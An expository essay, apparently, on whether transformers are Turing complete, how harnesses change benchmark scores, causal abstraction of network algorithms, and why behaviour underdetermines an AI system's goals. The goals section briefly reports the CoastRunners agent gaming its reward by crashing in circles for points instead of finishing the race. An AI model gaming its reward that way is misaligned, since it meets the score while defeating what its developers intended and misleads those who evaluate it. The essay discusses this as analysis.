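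The network stays the same size however long the computation runs. For a machine with two states and three symbols, each vector needs only 27 numbers. Pérez and colleagues also limited how much computation could go into encoding the input and testing for a final output, so that neither step could do the computation in place of the network.

The network is idealised in that its numbers must have arbitrary precision, so that it can distinguish any two positions in the text. With fixed precision, there are only finitely many codes for positions, so adding them to the tokens just enlarges the vocabulary. Without information about positions, the output of a transformer of this kind depends only on the proportions of different symbols in its input. It can't determine whether a text contains an even number of *a*'s, because *a* and *aa* have the same proportions. Pérez and colleagues concluded that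 their transformer is not Turing complete with fixed precision, which is what real hardware provides.

*Attention is Turing-Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021) presented the result again for transformers with "hard" attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring positions. Models used in practice usually spread the weight over more positions.

### A growing text as memory

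*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) avoids the need for unlimited precision by putting the unlimited memory in the text. The proof uses a Lag system, a kind of string-rewriting system that the logician Hao Wang described in 1963. At each step, the system reads the first two symbols of a string, adds one or two symbols to the end according to a rule for that pair, and deletes the first symbol. If the rule for *ab* is to add *d*, *abc* becomes *bcd*. One Lag system with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules simulates a universal Turing machine.

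The language model only has to apply the rules. A simple program stores the string, gives the model the first two symbols along with a fixed prompt, adds the model's answer to the end and moves on by one symbol. The string serves as the memory and can grow far beyond the context window, because the model receives only two of its symbols at a time.

For Meta's Llama 4, the prompt lists all the rules. An automated search revised the prompt until the model gave the right answer for all 1,857 pairs. The program always takes the most probable token and fixes every random seed, so the same pair should always produce the same answer. Since each step depends on only two symbols, this finite check covers computations of any length. Lewandowski and colleagues had obtained the same result with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but outsiders could no longer check it after Google retired that model, so they repeated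 the work on one with openly available weights.

Llama 4 serves here as a lookup table with 1,857 entries. A few lines of code that looked up the rules could replace it, and the whole system would still be universal. This doesn't refute the proof, since a Turing machine's own table is also finite and all its unlimited storage is on the tape. But the proof is about Llama 4 together with a program that reads a text from the front and lets it grow without limit. Standard decoding instead ignores the beginning of a text that has become too long for the context window.

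Lewandowski and colleagues obtained the same result from untrained networks. They gave a network random weights and froze them, then trained two other networks: an encoder, which turns each of the 249 symbols into an input for the random network, and a decoder, which turns the output back into a symbol. They tried three designs, one of them based on attention, with 30 random initialisations. Once the vectors had 64 numbers, every run ended with all 1,857 rules working.

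The encoding does part of the computing. A random network isn't built to follow this Lag system's rules, so the information about which rules to follow has to come from the trained encoder and decoder. But the encoder handles one symbol at a time, and each rule depends on two, so the random network has to combine them. If we numbered the programs that halt with even numbers and the rest with odd numbers, the encoding would already contain the answer for every program, but a code for 249 symbols can't contain the answers to infinitely many problems.

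If a network with random weights can be universal, we can't infer much about how useful or intelligent a model is from its universality. In response to the charge that language models only stitch together likely patterns without reasoning, *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?* (Poggio and Buchet, 2026) argues that a transformer is a fully programmable computer. But an untrained network is universal in the same sense as Llama 4, and it can't even continue a sentence sensibly. So universality can't be what distinguishes a model that reasons from one that doesn't.

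Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that training improves a model's "programmability", which is how easily people can find an input that makes it do what they want. People can instruct a trained model in English, but to instruct a random network they first have to train a code. Programmability is more informative than universality, though it depends on who is giving the instructions.

### One model or a family of models?

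In *Position*, Cui, Wei and He (2026) object that many proofs of Turing completeness don't describe any single model, developing a complaint Akhlaghpour made in a 2024 blog post. They define a fixed system as a triple (*T*, *D*, *C*). *T* is a trained transformer with fixed weights, window and precision, and *D* is the rule that picks the next token. *C* is the context manager, which stores the text and decides what enters the window at each step. A type of system is Turing complete only if, for every computable function, a single system of that type computes it for inputs of every length.

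Cui and colleagues examined 14 papers that people often cite to show that transformers are Turing complete. All 14 assume a context window that grows with the task, and 12 also assume growing or unlimited numerical precision. Cui and colleagues think these proofs describe a family of ever larger models, with different models needed for longer inputs. They compare this to a family of circuits, none of which is universal by itself.

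The comparison seems too harsh on Pérez and colleagues, whose transformer keeps the same weights for inputs of every length. This transformer has one finite description that determines what it does at every level of precision, much as the rules of Python are the same on small and large computers. The circuits that together solve the halting problem have no such description. Still, the proof shows only that a design is Turing complete, not that any model someone could run is.

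Suppose a language model in a fixed system has to decide whether two rows of binary digits, separated by a marker, are identical. Its context window holds 1,000 tokens, its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and each digit and the marker take up one token each. If each row has 100 digits, the input is 201 tokens long. It fits in the window, so a suitable model can compare the rows directly.

If each row has 100,000 digits, the input no longer fits. Suppose that whenever the window is nearly full, the context manager has the model replace the text in it with a shorter summary and then take in more of the input. When the model reaches the marker, everything it retains about the first row is in the window, which can have only about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different contents. But there are about 10³⁰¹⁰³ possible rows, so at least two different rows leave the window with the same contents. If the second row is identical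 to one of these, then whatever its training, the system gives the same answer whichever of the two was the first row, and one of those answers is wrong.

A model with a window of 250,000 tokens could do the task, but it would be a different system and would fail on longer rows. We can instead keep the small window and change the context manager. In the method that Cui and colleagues call appending, the model receives the front of the text, and at each step the program adds one token to the end and deletes the first. The text keeps its length and passes through the window repeatedly, so a suitable model can mark off matching digits without summarising anything. They prove that this method lets a transformer with a two-token window do any task that a Turing machine can do with memory proportional to the length of the input.

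The table lists their results and the earlier ones they cite. Each row describes the most a fixed system can do with a suitable transformer.

| What the context manager does | Power of the whole system |
|---|---|
| Summarises old text | No more than a finite automaton |
| Deletes one token and adds one at each step | A Turing machine with memory proportional to its input |
| Deletes one token and adds one or two at each step | Any Turing machine |
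| Lets the model read and write external memory | Any Turing machine |

An occasional extra token is enough to remove the limit on memory. In the Lag system that Llama 4 imitates, only 14 of the 1,857 rules add two symbols, and without them the string could never grow.

Cui and colleagues exclude context managers that can run general programs, because if *C* can execute Python, the system is Turing complete even if *T* is useless. Simpler additions than a Python interpreter are enough for agents, which are language models that run in a loop and use tools. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a fixed transformer with finite precision is not Turing complete, but that for every Turing machine there is an agent that does the same computation using finite-precision transformers, a memory and simple tools.

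### One model, two scores

Where we draw the boundary of the system also affects measurements. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based games whose rules and goal players have to discover for themselves. Scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with people. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls its tools, its memory between requests and its context, as the technology news site TNW explains in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

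According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own context management to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shorten long conversations by "compaction", a form of summarising. These were the best scores with each harness, reached at different reasoning settings. The scores were 62.7% and 98.6% at the maximum setting, and 35.2% and 96.7% with the setting at "none".

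OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and used compaction. The official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

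The table of context managers doesn't explain these differences. If a model's notes or summaries must fit in a fixed window, the system is a finite automaton under either harness, and summarising is the least powerful method in the table. Summarising can still work well in practice because the games are finite, so the model needs to retain only what matters for the next moves. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness where it could run code. For a maze game, the model wrote programs that found routes, handled combat and predicted patrols' movements. A random network connected to Python would also be part of a Turing complete system, but it wouldn't have written those programs.

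OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its products. ARC Prize wants a common interface for comparing models from different companies, and now reports both scores. Either setup is reasonable, but we have to use the same one for every model we compare. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

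### Words and performance

Much of the dispute about Turing completeness is likewise about which system people mean. Lewandowski and colleagues call universality intrinsic to decoding because a model's text already serves as its memory, and their only change is to let the text grow. Cui and colleagues say that universality depends on context management because most ways of handling the text don't let it grow. Yet they accept a 2024 forerunner of the Lag system proof as a result about a fixed transformer. The two groups agree about what the program does but disagree about which part of it to credit for its universality.

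We can't learn from definitions how reliably a model follows rules, or whether it has learned a method that still works on longer inputs. The proof for Llama 4 assumes that the model never makes a mistake. If a hardware or software change caused one error per million steps, a run of a billion steps would contain about a thousand errors. Cui and colleagues also warn that Turing completeness doesn't show whether a model can learn a solution or use it robustly.

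Lewandowski and colleagues make the stronger claim that when language models fail at planning or mathematics, we can't blame an inherent computational limit, because some prompt would have produced the right behaviour. Their theorem supports this only for a system whose text can grow without limit. Even then, the required prompt might be a complete program written in the Lag system's 249 symbols, and running it might take longer than anyone could wait. The theorem doesn't show whether better wording would have helped someone who asked an ordinary chatbot to plan a journey, which we would have to test by trying other wordings.

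## Is there a fact about which algorithm a trained network runs?

Even if a language model is part of a Turing complete system, we can't infer from this how it does any particular task. Engineers know how the 8-bit adder works because they designed it, but nobody designs the steps a neural network follows. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer responds to the one before, until most of its outputs are right. The trained network is a little like Kripke's machine that fell from the sky, except that researchers can read and change any value inside the network while it runs and see what happens.

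An algorithm is more specific than a function. To add 1, 2 and 3, we can add 1 and 2 first or 2 and 3 first. The answer is 6 either way, but the intermediate result is 3 in one case and 5 in the other.

### Swapping values between two inputs

Causal abstraction is one way to tell such algorithms apart. We match each variable of the algorithm to some part of the network, then check whether changing the part has the same effect on the output as changing the variable. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that one group of its neurons (the units whose values make up a layer) stores *x* + *y*, another stores *z*, and a later layer adds the two.

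To test this, we run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the values in the first group. We then run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the values in that group with the recorded ones. This is an interchange intervention. If the hypothesis is right, the group now stores 9 instead of 3, so the network should output 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

A single swap may not be enough to tell the hypotheses apart. If the group stored *y* + *z*, the output would also be 12, because 5 + 6 + 1 = 12. The two hypotheses give different outputs if the values come from (2, 4, 7) instead.

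| What the group stores | Output for (1, 2, 3) with values from (4, 5, 6) | Output for (1, 2, 3) with values from (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 9 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 12 |
| *x* + *z* | 12 | 11 |
| *x* | 9 | 7 |

There are only 1,000 possible inputs, and so a million ordered pairs, which a computer could try one by one.

Another common method is to train a probe, a small program that reads a quantity off a network's internal values. Geiger and colleagues point out that a probe can find information the network doesn't use to produce its output. If the network contained *x* + *y* but never used it, a probe might still detect the sum, but the swap would leave the output at 6.

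Swaps also test the kind of conditional that Chalmers requires a physical computer to satisfy. After a swap, one part of the network is in the state for (2, 4, 7) and the rest is in the state for (1, 2, 3), a combination that may never occur in normal use.

### A language model that adds

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied the method to GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers. They trained it further until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error.

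Trained networks usually spread a quantity over many neurons, which also carry other quantities, so one can't swap a single quantity by swapping the values of a few neurons. For a sum such as 1 + 2 + 3, each layer of GPT-2 small produces 4,608 values. Pîslar and colleagues used a program to search for a rotation of these values, much like turning the axes of a graph. They wanted a rotation after which swapping 256 of the new coordinates would have the effect that an algorithm predicted. They scored each algorithm by the proportion of swaps for which the network gave the predicted output.

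They could find *x*, *y* and *z* separately up to layer 4, but only the total at layer 11. In the layers between, no partial sum fitted well. The best fit was *x* + *y*, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it can use *x* but not *z* when it processes *y*.

Pîslar and colleagues concluded that these layers represent different quantities for different inputs. They therefore combined several algorithms, matching each input to the algorithm that suited it or to none. The more inputs a combination covered, the less accurate it was. An algorithm without intermediate steps would never be wrong, but we would learn nothing from it about how the network adds. So GPT-2 small may have no fixed pair of numbers that it adds first. This finding comes from experiments on this network and doesn't depend on any general doubt about algorithms.

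### Matching any algorithm to any network

A rotation is a fairly simple map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be as complicated as we like, provided it is reversible. They proved that we can then match any algorithm for a task to any network that meets five conditions:

1. We can list the possible inputs as a first, a second, a third and so on, as we can with texts.
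2. Different inputs always produce different values in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the values leads to that output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network already gives the right answers.

Sutter and colleagues think real models come close to meeting these conditions. They proved that transformers with random weights and unlimited numerical precision almost certainly meet the second.

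The network that adds three numbers shows roughly how the proof works. Each layer retains the whole input, so a complicated enough map can recover (1, 2, 3) from the layer's values, calculate *x* + *y* and put the result in its own coordinate. Suppose we replace this 3 with the 6 from (2, 4, 7). No real input produces a 6 for *x* + *y* together with information about (1, 2, 3), so we can define the map to translate this combination back into layer values that make the network output 9. To match the algorithm that starts with *y* + *z*, we define another map, under which the corresponding replacement makes the network output 12. The third condition guarantees that suitable layer values exist.

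Here the map contains the algorithm, as Putnam's map from the rock contained the traffic light. But unlike Putnam's map, which failed when we asked what the rock would have done in other circumstances, the new maps give the right result for every swap. Chalmers tried to exclude false implementations by requiring a separate physical region for each variable. This requirement excludes the new maps only if we apply it to the neurons themselves rather than to the new coordinates, each of which can depend on every neuron in the layer.

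The theorem shows only that a map exists, and only for networks that already do the task. Sutter and colleagues also trained maps for networks that couldn't do it. In one task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm first determines whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. The models came from Pythia, a family of language models available in different sizes and stages of training.

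Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet when Sutter and colleagues used a non-linear map on models of every size with random weights, the swaps gave the predicted output 100% of the time. For the largest model, the most complicated map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, even before the model began to learn the task at about step 3,000. Linear maps, which include rotations, fit better as the model's performance improved and came close to perfect only at the end.

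In a second task, a small network was given two pairs of items and had to answer yes if both pairs matched or neither did. With random weights and the most complicated map, the swaps gave the predicted output more than 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

A network with random weights has learned nothing about mangoes or names, so the success must come largely from the trained map. The trained encoder and decoder had a similar role when Lewandowski and colleagues made random networks follow the rules of a Lag system.

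Two other results show that these maps achieve less in practice than the theorem allows. Sutter and colleagues found that a map that did well on new sentences with names from its training data had low accuracy on new names. For the task with two pairs, they never managed to match the network to an algorithm that first copies one item and then computes the answer in a single step. The algorithm's score stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which they attribute to the maps' limited capacity.

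### How complicated may the map be?

The test excludes almost nothing if we allow every map, but if we allow only linear maps, we may miss quantities that a network stores in some other way. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these risks, and recommend deciding case by case.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, respond by defining implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. They note that some small recurrent networks store symbols non-linearly, but that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores an algorithm's variable this way. They accept that if any map is allowed, every network that meets the five conditions implements every algorithm for its task. They find even this weak notion useful, because we can use the map to change the network's behaviour in ways we can predict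 from the algorithm. But they think some true claims of this kind explain nothing.

One of their examples is a circuit for the task with two pairs. The natural algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the two results. The circuit also compares the first pair, but it does not use the result and computes the final answer directly from all four items. We can work out whether the second pair matches from the first comparison and the final answer, so a map can translate the circuit's states into those of the natural algorithm. However, changing the stored result of the first comparison does not change the circuit's output. To get the change the algorithm predicts, we would also have to rewire the part that computes the answer. Most people would say this circuit does not run the natural algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this judgment reflects what we expect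 of a good explanation.

In their view, a good explanation should help us predict what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after further training. If a child uses the natural algorithm to solve the task with shapes and faces, she should also solve it with arrows that point up or down. They cite similar evidence from language models that judge whether a price lies between two numbers. Researchers who had used linear maps to locate the relevant variables could better predict how a model would do on variants of the task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

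This gives the limit on the map more support than a convention has. Someone who measures a table in inches and someone who uses centimetres will agree about whether it fits through a door. But a researcher who trusts the complicated map for Juana and Kristi will wrongly expect it to work for other names.

But predictive success doesn't fully settle which algorithm a network runs. Two algorithms for the same function give the same predictions as long as the network works properly, and differ only in their predictions about errors, interventions and further training. We also have to decide which new inputs matter and how much accuracy to give up for a simpler description. Geiger and colleagues accept that the right limit may differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task. These choices are partly up to us, but a single researcher can choose a limit without anyone else's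 agreement and test how well the resulting description predicts. A shared standard does make it easier to compare results.

Even a linear map can be too powerful. Suppose a layer holds *y* and *z* in separate neurons and nothing has added them yet. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees does the adding, because one new coordinate is proportional to *y* + *z* and the other to *y* − *z*. For (1, 2, 3), the sum is 5 and the difference is −1. If we replace the 5 with the 11 from (2, 4, 7) and rotate back, *y* becomes 5 and *z* becomes 6. The network then outputs 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, as it would if it had already stored *y* + *z*.

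Similarly, in GPT-2 small, the hypothesis that a layer stores the total passed the test perfectly in every layer, including the early ones, where the network had not yet added anything. Aaronson's point that a map should be too weak to solve the problem itself therefore applies here too, and even a rotation is strong enough to add. One safeguard, which Pîslar and colleagues used, is to check whether we can also swap *y* or *z* alone.

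### What finite tests can't show

Most people who evaluate language models use benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions, and never look inside the models. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, argue that success on a benchmark can't establish that a model has learned a rule. They apply Kripke's puzzle about quus to a model's training data. However many sums the model has got right, its record also fits functions that differ from addition on sums it hasn't been given. Testing it on harder or less familiar sums doesn't solve the problem, because the record is still finite.

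They also consider the reply that a community's practice determines which answers are correct. They say that other speakers keep correcting a person who misuses a word, whereas a benchmark is an unchanging record of judgments about a fixed set of cases. Even if practice determines which answer is correct, we can't learn from it what capacity in the model produces that answer.

Barman and colleagues propose testing two capacities more directly. The first is abstraction, or replacing specific numbers with variables and applying the resulting formula to new numbers. In one of their problems, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. A model should produce the formula (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d* and then use it to calculate that a laboratory earns $3,485 if it makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and another 53, and sells the rest for $17 each.

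They tested ten models on 214 pairs of this kind. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, two sizes of an openly available model, solved 91.6% and 90.2% of the new problems directly. When they had to use their own formulas, they solved 86.9% and 72.0%. Their scores with the formulas fell to 43.5% and 30.4% for the most demanding range of numbers. The larger model found the right formula for 191 problems. It applied the formula correctly to 181 of them with the ordinary numbers, but only 90 with the most demanding ones.

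The second capacity is recursion, which means applying a procedure repeatedly to its own output. Barman and colleagues gave the models a rule for adding column by column, much like the table for the two-state adder, and asked them to write down every intermediate state. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, the share of sums that Qwen3-32B got right fell from 90% to 39%, and Llama-3.1-70B's share fell from 82% to zero.

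These falls in accuracy alone don't show that a model isn't following the rule. If Qwen3-32B followed it with a 2.1% chance of a slip in each column, it would get 90% of five-digit sums right and 48% of 35-digit sums, which is close to its actual score. The same calculation predicts 25% for Llama, which got none right, so slips at a constant rate don't explain its result. The written steps reveal more. At five digits, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums came with a correct sequence of states, so the model usually reached the answer without carrying out the rule correctly on the page. We would need something like an interchange intervention to find out what happened inside it.

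Smaller models that Barman and colleagues trained on addition failed more abruptly. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, got 94% of sums right at those lengths but only 0.1% with 16 or 17 digits. Another small model, Qwen3-0.6B, was trained on numbers of up to 20 digits. With 23 or 24 digits, it got 34% of sums right when it was given extra information about which column each digit belongs to, and none when it wasn't.

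Barman and colleagues describe their experiments as narrow. They told the models which quantities to replace with variables, and some of the original word problems may have been in the training data. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores don't show how well the best current models would do.

A more basic difficulty is that the new tests are also finite, so they don't resolve Kripke's sceptical challenge. They are still better evidence than a benchmark score, because they can detect when a model reached a correct answer in the wrong way.

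### Missing evidence and missing facts

Barman and colleagues use Kripke's argument to explain a problem that is partly a lack of evidence. If we fix a model's weights, its context window and the rule for choosing each token, and ignore hardware faults, its output is determined for every text that fits in the window. Nobody can test all of the roughly 10²⁰⁰ pairs of 100-digit numbers, but if the model would add one pair incorrectly, that is already a fact about it. More tests could reveal the error, and a proof about the weights might cover every pair at once, as a proof about the adder's circuit can.

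The model has no output for numbers too long to fit in its context window. What a larger version would output for them depends on how we enlarge it, as with Kripke's multiplying machine. So no test of the existing model could show whether it computes addition or a function that differs from addition only for numbers too long to fit.

Claims about algorithms divide in much the same way. It is a matter of fact whether a particular rotation of a particular layer passes the test for *x* + *y*, and Pîslar and colleagues could measure this. Some claims are false under every map. Suppose a layer holds only *x* + *y* and *z*. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) then produce the same values in that layer, although *y* + *z* is 5 for the first and 4 for the second, so no map, however complicated, can recover *y* + *z* from it. Sutter's theorem doesn't apply to such a network, because the layer has lost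 information about the input.

Suppose two algorithms fit a network equally well under the same limit on maps, and yield the same predictions about every intervention, error and effect of further training that we care about. Then there is no further fact about which one the network really runs. It has both structures, just as the three-range gate implements both AND and OR. If an algorithm fits only when we place no limit on the maps, the match shows little more than that each layer preserves the input and can still lead to every output.

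## Do limited resources leave an AI system's goals and errors undetermined?

A chess program might search six moves ahead, three for each player, and score the position at the end of every possible sequence by counting pieces. A queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, and the opponent's pieces count against it. Checkmate counts for more than all the pieces together. The program then plays the move that guarantees it the best score. It might take a pawn and so allow the opponent to win its queen on the eighth move, just beyond the end of the search.

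We could say that the program aims to win and made a mistake because it didn't search far enough. We could also say that it aims for the best score after six moves and did what it should. Both descriptions fit this move and every other move the working program will ever make, but they differ on which events are errors. If a hardware fault makes the program leave the pawn alone and so keep its queen, that move is an error under the second description but not under the first.

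| Event | If the program aims to win | If it aims for the best six-move score |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the pawn and later loses its queen | error | correct |
| A fault makes it leave the pawn alone | correct, by luck | error |

Kripke's point that a device malfunctions only relative to a program applies here to goals. The disagreement in the table arises because the program's search is limited. If the program could search to the end of every game, it would score only finished games, so the best score and the best result would be the same.

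### One set of moves, many goals

Even without such limits, behaviour doesn't determine a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that different goals, each paired with a different way of pursuing it, can produce the same behaviour. Their paper is about machines that infer what people want, but the theorem applies to anything that acts.

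A system's policy, π, is a complete list of what it would do in every situation. A reward function *R* represents a goal by giving each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, well or badly. A planner and a reward function fit the policy if *p*(*R*) = π. The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that fits the policy when paired with that reward function. The one-line proof uses the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

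Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the system would do in situations that never arise, so more evidence about behaviour wouldn't remove the difficulty. They describe three extreme readings that fit any policy. Suppose the chess program can take the pawn, move its queen or castle, and it takes the pawn.

| Reading | Reward for taking the pawn | Reward for moving the queen | Reward for castling | What the planner does |
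|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-free | 0 | 0 | 0 | follows the policy, whatever the rewards |
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | 0 | picks the highest reward |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 | 0 | 0 | picks the lowest reward |

If we assign rewards in the same way in every position, all three readings fit every move. The program never makes an error on the goal-free and fully rational readings, while on the anti-rational reading every move is the worst one available.

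The three extreme readings are nearly as simple as any reading of the same policy can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Together, these determine the policy, so no description of them can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each extreme reading adds only a line or two to that description, such as "give 1 point for the move in the policy and 0 for any other".

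Simplicity doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite either. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back before choosing actions, the policy stays the same and the description grows by about two minus signs. We can therefore describe the chess program as trying to lose but choosing its moves badly.

Counting running time as well as length doesn't help determine the system's goals. The goal-free reading runs as fast as the policy. The fully rational reading needs to run the policy only once if its planner can read the reward function's code and find the policy there. Otherwise, in a position with 30 legal moves, it might have to run the policy 30 times, once to find the reward for each move.

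These results assume a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They also argue, but don't prove, that the intended description of a person is much more complex than the extreme ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much the last digits of someone's social security number affect what they will pay for goods, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. One objection is that even a long description may be the shortest possible. If people act as they do because something in their brains applies a planner to a set of goals, the shortest description of their behaviour might include both. The extreme descriptions would then be slightly longer, because we construct them from that description.

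The objection works well for the chess program, because the shortest description of its moves is surely the search and the piece count. But if anything, simplicity then favours the reading that the program aims for the best six-move score, rather than the reading its designers probably had in mind, that it aims to win. The search already computes that score, whereas winning is an added goal that lies mostly beyond the search. On the simpler reading, the program was right to take the pawn.

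### What might narrow the choice?

We could give the program more time. If it then searches eight moves ahead and leaves the pawn alone, this suggests that it was trying to win all along, though we would expect the same change if it aims for the best score at the end of its search, however long that is. We also have to decide how it should use the extra time. If the code fixes the search at six moves, the program will make the same move until someone edits the code. One programmer might raise the six to eight, while another might keep it and use the time to count the pieces more carefully. The test can still provide evidence against a goal. If longer searches improved the program's piece count but made it lose more games, we would have reason to doubt that it aims to win.

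What a program would do with unlimited time can also be a poor guide to what the actual machine does. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), mention a kind of chess program that would choose the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Judged by the moves it would eventually make, this program aims to win and never errs, but in a tournament it would lose every game by running out of time.

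Looking inside a system can show which goal it has when its behaviour fits more than one. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has three kings and two tens, and she loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. He has been betting confidently. She matches his bet, which ends the hand. She may want the money and judge from the cards that he probably doesn't have the tens, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he does. If we find that her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and bets when that chance is above one half, then she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and bets when it is below one half, she wants him to win.

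Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the parts of the algorithm mean what their names suggest. The parts of brains and trained networks don't come with names. Swapping internal values can show what role a value plays, but the result depends on which maps we allow.

The names in the chess program are clear, but we can't learn from them whether a high score is the goal or only a means to winning. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, suggests distinguishing goals from means by looking at what a system will trade for what. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, usually protects its queen but will sacrifice it if that leads to a win, so the queen is a means. The six-move program will also give up its queen for a checkmate within six moves, but it will pass up a checkmate in ten moves to win a pawn. Even this exact account of its trades fits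 both a player who wants to win but can't see far and one who wants the best score after six moves.

Training history is another kind of evidence about a system's goals. AlphaZero's training favoured whatever led to wins, which is a good reason to say that it aims to win, even though its search is limited too. But its training games fit narrower goals equally well, such as beating opponents that play as it does. We can test AlphaZero against unusual opponents, but if it loses, we still have to decide whether it failed to achieve its goal or had only ever aimed to beat familiar opponents.

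A system's training history can also conflict with what its developers wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a system that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners. Instead of finishing the course, it exploited a bug and earned a high score by crashing around in circles. It did very well by the score that training rewarded but failed by the standard of a race.

The developers can settle which standard applies by saying what the system is for, as the maker of the 8-bit adder can. If they specify that the chess program should win, losing the queen is an error, whatever the code contains. But "specification" can mean either the formula they wrote down or the result they wanted from it. In CoastRunners, the formula rewarded circling, while the developers wanted the system to finish the course. Stating that goal also wouldn't have made the system stop circling.

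### Building the limits into the standard

It seems harsh to call it an error whenever a program fails to do something that no program on its computer could do. Russell and Subramanian therefore propose a standard that takes the computer into account. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is a number measuring how good the results are. No real chess computer can do this, because finding the best move takes longer than the rules allow. They call a program bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better on average in the same environments:

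*l*ₒₚₜ = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*)

Here *V* is the expected utility of running program *l* on machine *M* in the environments *E*, and "argmax" picks out the program with the highest *V*. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory. That is 2²⁶ bits, so the memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of 2²⁶ programs. Most of them can't play chess, but at least one has the best expected results against a given group of grandmasters under tournament rules. Even that program may sometimes make the mistake of losing its queen on the eighth move. This doesn't make it a bad program, because no program that avoids the loss would do better overall.

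They also discuss a machine that sorts letters, which has to read each address and choose a bin before the next letter arrives. Suppose it can use three rules, with times and values taken from another of their examples. The rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their average values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. The machine should use the 7-second rule if letters arrive every 8 seconds, and the 5-second rule if they arrive every 6 seconds.

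The best choice changes again if the deadline is uncertain. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within 10 seconds, the slowest rule finishes in time in only 30% of cases, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second rule finishes in time in half of cases, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. So if the machine uses the 5-second rule and misdirects a letter that the slowest rule would have sent to the right bin, the program is at fault when letters arrive every 8 seconds, but not when they arrive every 6.

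This removes the main objection to judging a limited machine by an unlimited standard, but we still have to supply the goal. Russell and Subramanian describe the utility function as external to the agent, since it defines the designer's problem and the program need not represent it. The six-move search is optimal if utility means the score after six moves, but some other program might do better on the same computer if utility means games won.

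We also have to say which limits belong to the machine and which to the program. If the chip can't search more than six moves, the program may be the best that the chip can run. If only the code sets that limit, a program that searches seven moves may be better. Once we have made these choices, there is a fact about whether a better program exists, though often nobody knows it. Russell and Subramanian, for example, say they can't yet name the best chess program for their 8-megabyte computer.

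### Three scores for one model

Similar choices affect how researchers measure current AI systems. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run.

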